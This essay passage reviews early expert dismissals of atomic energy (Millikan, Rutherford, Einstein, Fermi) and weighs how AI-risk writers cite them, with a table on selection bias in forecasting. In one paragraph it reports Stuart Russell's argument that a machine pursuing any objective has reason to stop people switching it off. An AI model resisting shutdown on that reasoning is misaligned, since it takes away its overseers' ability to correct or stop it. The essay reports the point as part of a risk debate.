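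Adding Einstein to the list helps less than his fame suggests. Topper and Vincent (2007), in *Einstein's 1934 two-blackboard derivation of energy-mass equivalence*, give the source of his remark as a press conference in Pittsburgh on 28 December 1934. Einstein said he felt "absolutely (or at least nearly) sure" that nobody would be able to convert matter into energy for practical purposes. He compared the attempt to shooting birds in the dark in a country with few birds. This was Rutherford's argument about missed targets again. Einstein had also recently spent three winters at Caltech as Millikan's guest, and Millikan was in Pittsburgh for the same conference. (Lists of bad predictions often give Einstein a blunter line and date it 1932, usually without a source.)

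Einstein had been more hopeful when physicists knew less. Einstein (1920), in *On New Sources of Energy*, told a Berlin newspaper that tremendous new sources of power were "not at all unlikely". He added that progress might be rapid if the rays released by one disintegration could cause others, which is close to the idea of a chain reaction. Millikan had also grown more doubtful by 1928, and in 1936 Niels Bohr said that the goal of atomic power seemed more remote the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions. The reactions they had seen by then were in fact useless as a source of power.

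### Fermi's ten per cent and the reaction to fission

Badash and colleagues traced what physicists thought during 1939 from letters, laboratory notebooks and newspapers, which they trusted more than later memories. Opinion about atomic energy changed quickly. At Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer first "proved" that fission was impossible. A few hours later he saw the pulses from splitting uranium on an oscilloscope. Within minutes he was suggesting that the process should release neutrons, and soon he was talking about power and bombs. John Dunning of Columbia wrote in his notebook on 25 January, "Here is real atomic energy!" The New York Times conceded in an editorial that Rutherford and Millikan might have been wrong, so people were already citing the two men together when fission was first reported. At Millikan's Caltech, the physicists who heard about fission from Oppenheimer treated it as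 a purely scientific problem and went on studying light elements.

The next doubt was whether fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Frisch at first thought a chain reaction was impossible, because otherwise the world's uranium deposits would not still exist. Rutherford had made the same argument from the Earth's long survival.

Szilard, by then in New York, wanted physicists to keep their results from Germany. Around the beginning of February, Rabi took the proposal to Enrico Fermi, who answered, "Nuts!" By Szilard's account, Fermi explained that a chain reaction was only a "remote possibility", and when Rabi pressed him, he put it at ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Fermi was answering a question about uranium, after the discovery of fission. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, published on the If Anyone Builds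 It companion website to a 2025 book about the dangers of AI, conflates this exchange with Szilard's idea of 1933.

Fermi's estimate is a poor example of an expert dismissal. An event with a ten per cent chance should happen one time in ten, so the outcome does not prove him wrong. Rabi objected to what Fermi did with the number, and that objection applies more strongly to Millikan's advice to sleep in peace. Fermi also tested the question. By April, teams in Paris and New York had found between two and three and a half neutrons per fission. Fermi had agreed in March to delay publication to keep the work secret, but the French team published anyway. Within a week of its paper of 22 April, officials in both Britain and Germany were trying to secure uranium.

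Most physicists still doubted that anyone could build a bomb soon. On 16 April Bohr told colleagues at Princeton that separating enough uranium-235 would take "the entire efforts of a country". Henry Tizard, the British government's chief scientific adviser, thought that a bomb was impossible, and many physicists expected to leave the problem to the next generation. In the spring of 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium-235, whereas earlier estimates had been in tons. Bohr was nearly right about the effort, but the United States was willing to make it and spent about two billion dollars.

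## What the example is used to show about AI

Writers on AI use the early dismissals of atomic energy in an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. Leading physicists confidently said that nobody would get useful energy from the atom.
2. People got it within a few years.
3. So an expert's confident dismissal is weak evidence that a technology is impossible or far off.
4. So nobody should rely on advanced AI being distant or harmless.

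Writers on AI rarely cite Millikan directly. They nearly always cite Rutherford, often together with Fermi, probably because "moonshine" is shorter and Szilard's walk makes a better story. Millikan appears mainly in general lists of failed predictions. His closest connection to the AI debate is on the website of the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, which hosts the 1928 address. Gwern's *'x-risk' directory*, a long reading list on threats to human survival, includes the 1930 address among papers on AI and pandemics, but contains no argument based on it.

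### Who makes the argument, and how strongly

In 2014, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, cited Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy in response to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had suggested that such breakthroughs in AI were centuries off. Russell said that an authoritative statement of impossibility and the idea that overturns it may be only hours apart. He added that the example was not proof of anything about AI, but he thought a convincing argument that the risk was more than infinitesimal was enough to justify concern.

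Russell answered similar dismissals in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), without mentioning Rutherford. A report from AI100, a long-running study of AI, had said that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. Russell complained that the report offered no evidence, and compared its claim to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He also replied to people who thought the problem too distant to matter, saying that nobody who detected an asteroid due to hit the earth in 2069 would wait until 2068 to start work.

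Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of catastrophe from AI, went further in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He predicted that no sign unmistakable to everyone would show that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was close before somebody had built it, and cited flight and nuclear engineering as precedents. AGI usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. About a decade earlier, he had used Rutherford for a different argument, that an AI's intelligence might jump after crossing a threshold, much as activity in a pile of uranium jumps once the pile is large enough to sustain a chain reaction.

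The philosopher Toby Ord was more careful in *The Precipice* (2020), writing that denials by eminent scientists are a reason to be sceptical of a technology, but not a reason to "bet our lives against it".

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares tell the story of Fermi's "Nuts!" instead of Rutherford's speech. They conclude from it that a few people can sometimes see a drastic change coming before everyone else, and that even a renowned expert's first intuition is a poor guide to such a change. They reject the moral that every remote possibility of death deserves attention. They also dismiss attempts to defend Fermi with physical arguments, because people can always find plausible arguments against things that are true. That is correct, but people can find plausible arguments for false things just as easily, so the point doesn't favour either side.

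A June 2025 essay in UnHerd argued that an educated person in the early 1930s, with Soddy on one side and Rutherford on the other, should have felt "significant uncertainty", and therefore some fear. The essay compared this with the split among three pioneers of modern AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn of extinction, while Yann LeCun has called the idea "preposterously ridiculous". The essay's author still thought that humanity would most likely survive.

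The essay describes a disagreement among physicists that the four-step argument leaves out. Badash and colleagues quote the physicist Oliver Lodge looking forward in 1919 to a fuel without ash, dirt or smoke. Aston said in 1922 that the release of atomic energy might well be "the greatest achievement of the human race". Somebody who polled eminent scientists in the 1920s would have heard both this optimism and Millikan's dismissal.

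Averaging two experts' opinions is not a reliable rule either. The essay treats Soddy as the one who was right, but he had also thought that radioactivity might burst a planet. Anyone who gave that idea even odds because Soddy was eminent would have worried needlessly.

### Timing, surprise and reassurance

The fourth step of the argument conflates separate claims about when a technology will arrive, whether people will foresee it, and whether it could do terrible harm.

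The atomic case shows that an expert's dismissal of a technology can prove wrong within ten years, but the dismissal does not mean that the technology is close. In his 1928 address, Millikan dismissed energy from both disintegration and fusion. His claim about disintegration failed within ten years, but 98 years later there is still no fusion power.

The atomic case better supports Yudkowsky's claim about surprise, though it contains two surprises with different causes. Fission surprised physicists in December 1938 because they had not thought of a heavy nucleus breaking in half. Although newspapers had openly discussed atomic bombs in 1939, Hiroshima surprised the public in 1945, mainly because governments had kept the work secret. Millikan's dismissal of atomic energy is evidence for the first kind of surprise, which less secrecy would not have prevented.

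Millikan's advice to "sleep in peace" is most relevant to claims that AI is safe. He told people that the Creator had built fool-proof elements into the world, and some of these claims also rely on a safeguard that supposedly cannot fail. Russell lists several, including the claim that people can always switch a machine off, LeCun's argument that AIs will not have destructive emotions unless engineers build them in, and the psychologist Steven Pinker's trust in the "culture of safety in advanced societies". Russell answers that a machine with any objective has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. He also points out that advanced societies had a culture of safety when Chernobyl and Fukushima happened.

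Some reassurances about catastrophic risk deserve belief, such as the one that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Physicists at Los Alamos worried that it might, and three of them, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, worked through the possible reactions. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* describes their analysis as a fairly definitive refutation based on well-established physics. Arthur Compton, who had earlier attacked Millikan's theory of cosmic rays, reportedly said that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million. According to the paper, it is hard to see how anyone could have calculated such a number. Still, Compton had at least considered how small the risk had to be before he would accept it, which Millikan did not do when he told people to sleep in peace.

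### Aird's objections and the replies

In *Failures in technology forecasting* (2020), Michael Aird examined the cases that Ord and Yudkowsky rely on. Both cite Rutherford, Fermi and Wilbur Wright, who reportedly said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. Yudkowsky also cites nuclear engineering in general. Aird largely agreed with their conclusions but thought the cases were less clear-cut than Ord and Yudkowsky implied.

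Rutherford's forecast may have helped cause its own failure, since it annoyed Szilard into looking for a way to prove it wrong. Fermi's "remote possibility" meant ten per cent, which might have been a good estimate. The evidence for Wright's remark is a 1908 speech in which Wright, by then famous, recalled something he had once said to his brother. He might have embellished it, or said it in a moment of frustration. The bomb project was secret, so Hiroshima is a doubtful guide to a field as open as AI was in 2020.

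One commenter on the essay said that if a dismissal can provoke the discovery it rules out, technology is even harder to predict than Ord and Yudkowsky had claimed. Aird partly conceded this. Another commenter argued that Fermi's ten per cent hardly helps, because a listener who hears "remote possibility" is misled whether the expert made a bad estimate or only described it badly. The commenter added that experts who privately give AGI a ten per cent chance may also have reasons to call it remote. Aird replied that people can ask those experts for a number, as Rabi asked Fermi.

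A third commenter thought that most twentieth-century expert predictions have flaws about as bad as these, so a determined critic can always find a reason not to count a failed one. This is the most serious objection because it applies to any example.

Millikan's case is useful here because almost none of Aird's complaints apply to it. He published the forecast under his own name in *Science*, with his reasons. He said flatly that disintegration would never supply more than a trivial amount of power, and he repeated the reassurance to a larger audience. Nobody has suggested that he was hiding a fear of weapons or that he provoked the discovery of fission. Aird speculated that writers kept returning to the same murky cases because clear ones are hard to find. Millikan's is fairly clear, but hardly anyone uses it. However, it does not add another technology to the list, because fission overturned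 both his forecast and Rutherford's.

### How much four failures can show

Aird's more important objection is that Ord and Yudkowsky probably did not pick their cases at random. People looking for failed dismissals will find some even if experts are nearly always right.

Suppose experts have confidently dismissed 1,000 technologies. If only 1% of those dismissals were wrong, there would be about ten failures to quote, and if 50% were wrong, there would be about 500. The chance of at least four failures is 99% in the first case and practically 100% in the second, so a reader who finds four learns almost nothing about which error rate is correct.

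If somebody had drawn four dismissals at random and all four had proved wrong, the evidence would be very different. That result is about six million times more likely if 50% of dismissals are wrong than if 1% are.

The calculation also depends on how many dismissals there were to search through:

| Confident dismissals on record | Chance of at least four failures if 1% are wrong | Chance if 50% are wrong |
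|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.004% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 2% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 99% | almost 100% |

(The figures treat each dismissal as independent, which flatters the atomic cases.)

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, made a similar point in a comment on Aird's essay. He argued that if there have been only 100 really important technologies, and atomic bombs and aeroplanes are two of them, then at least 2% of important technologies took almost the whole world by surprise. He suggested looking at technologies that sharply broke earlier trends, which would at least be a less biased sample than a few famous quotations. Aird accepted the point about important technologies and said he had not thought of it explicitly.

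So the famous cases cannot establish that experts are usually wrong when they dismiss a technology. Ord's advice holds even if they are rarely wrong, since an error rate of just 1% would be more than 3,000 times Compton's limit. The two numbers do not measure quite the same thing, because a failed dismissal means only that the technology arrives, and most technologies do not threaten everyone. But anyone who offers Millikan's kind of reassurance about AI has to explain why the remaining risk is small enough, and a good record among experts would not be enough to show that.

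### Forecasts that promised too much

Examples of excessive optimism about atomic energy are just as easy to find. Badash and colleagues recount that in 1900 the American chemist Henry Carrington Bolton wondered whether disks of radium would soon light bicycles. In 1955 Alex Lewyt, who ran a vacuum cleaner company, said that nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners would probably exist within ten years. Listverse (2007) lists his prediction alongside Rutherford's "moonshine" remark. Nuclear power stations were built, but Russell notes that the world added only about a tenth as much net nuclear capacity per year between 1991 and 2010 as it had just before Chernobyl.

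AI has its own examples of expert misjudgment. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Gary Marcus, in *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame*, gives the most prominence to Hinton's 2016 statement that deep learning would obviously outperform radiologists within five years. He lists it alongside Elon Musk's 2019 promise of over a million Tesla robotaxis by the following year. Driverless taxis arrived later, mostly from a different company. Marcus criticizes Hinton's forecast on the grounds that, as far as he knows, AI has not replaced a single radiologist. This is a slightly unfair test of the words quoted, since a system can read scans better than a doctor without taking the doctor's job.

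Selection distorts this list too. Muehlhauser (2016) studied past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, partly because people often cite the field's history of hype as a reason to discount new predictions. In a later passage that Aird quotes, Muehlhauser complains that most arguments about long-range forecasting are "purely anecdotal", with optimists listing forecasts that came true and pessimists listing ones that failed.

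An expert can also mislead people by saying nothing. In *On being wrong about AI*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls thinking in 2014 that somebody should be able to build a vastly better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet. He wondered why the experts weren't trying this and assumed they had a good reason he didn't know about. Large language models later did roughly what he had imagined.

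### When an impossibility claim can be extended

Counting failures settles little, so it makes more sense to look at the reasons an expert gives. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on existential risk, offers a useful way to do this in *Don't Worry*. He starts from "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen", a 1940 Scientific American article by J. Harrington whose title proved wrong.

Harrington described public alarm that uranium experiments at Columbia University might blow up New York. He then reported a French experiment in which the neutrons from fission were too fast to cause many further fissions, so the reaction died out. The French physicists had cautioned that this result might apply only to their arrangement, a large mass of uranium under water. Harrington added that most scientists thought it very likely applied in general.

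The claim was true only until engineers changed the conditions. In a reactor, a moderator slows the neutrons down so that they cause more fissions. In a bomb, the fuel is a kind of uranium or plutonium in which fast neutrons cause enough fissions to sustain a chain reaction. Sandberg concludes that solid evidence from known conditions does not automatically hold outside them. For the argument to work, he says, either nobody can change the conditions, or the result extends smoothly to new ones, or the impossibility is relevant to the risk. He presents these as alternatives, but relevance makes more sense as a requirement in every case, because even a certain impossibility gives no protection if it is unrelated to the danger.

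Millikan's argument passes this test only in part. His claim about the common elements passes, because no apparatus will change what their atoms weigh. But when he extended his conclusion from alpha particles to every way of breaking a nucleus, he assumed that the pattern continued smoothly, which the heavy end of Aston's curve contradicted. He dismissed uranium on the assumption that nobody could release its energy faster than natural decay did, but neutrons made a faster release possible. He recognized that fusion depended on whether people could make atom-building happen on earth, but he relied on cosmic rays to argue that they never could.

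Millikan's argument also failed the requirement of relevance, because he used the same physics to answer people who hoped for cheap power and people who feared destruction. Scarcity was a reasonable argument against replacing the world's coal with uranium, which would take a great deal of fuel, but not against a weapon, because a bomb needs only kilograms.

Sandberg sees the same mistake in claims that AI will stay safe because it is too unreliable to improve itself or carry out a dangerous task. A particular system may be that unreliable, but engineers are trying to make it more reliable. He also doubts the relevance of the argument that AI will always hallucinate, or make things up, because people do so too and some of them are dangerous.

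Aaronson reports that many of his academic colleagues expect language models to plateau when they run out of internet text to train on. Applying Sandberg's test means asking whether developers can make progress with something else, such as practice on problems whose answers a computer can check. The test can show that a sceptic has not proved something impossible, but the technology may still turn out to be very hard to develop.

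### The dispute in late 2026

The argument's first premise, that leading experts dismiss the technology, fits AI less well than it used to. In March 2025, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were saying that AGI was coming into view, and many academics regarded this as marketing (Fortune, 2025). As of late 2026, many leading researchers expect rapid progress, and much of the debate is about which limits remain and how quickly AI will change the rest of society.

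Some people still dismiss superintelligence outright. The computer scientist and author Cal Newport calls it a fairy tale but, unlike Millikan, does not tell people they can sleep in peace. He argues that companies chasing superintelligence can cause harm anyway, and compares one reckless push to succeed on a hacking test to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on the interstate.

The main disagreement is now about how quickly AI will advance. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect AI to take over AI research soon. Short forecasts were already common in the industry in 2025, when the UnHerd essay reported that nobody its author had spoken to at AI companies expected transformative AI to take more than ten years. Millikan's mistake does not support such forecasts, which need evidence from AI itself.

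The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect AI to keep improving quickly. But they think its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change.

These three are poor modern counterparts to Millikan, since they do not say that the technology is impossible or that nobody need worry. The year 1939 is a closer comparison than 1928. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews several studies of the years between the discovery of fission and the first bomb test, when scientists already knew that a bomb was possible in theory and some tried to control or prevent it.

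Bohr's 1939 remark about the efforts of a whole country was also a claim about organisation, and one government made the effort. Kapoor and his colleagues have a stronger case when an effect depends on millions of workplaces, hospitals and schools changing how they operate, because no single project can make those changes for them. The automation of AI research supports their case less, because one well-funded laboratory could reorganise itself without waiting for others.
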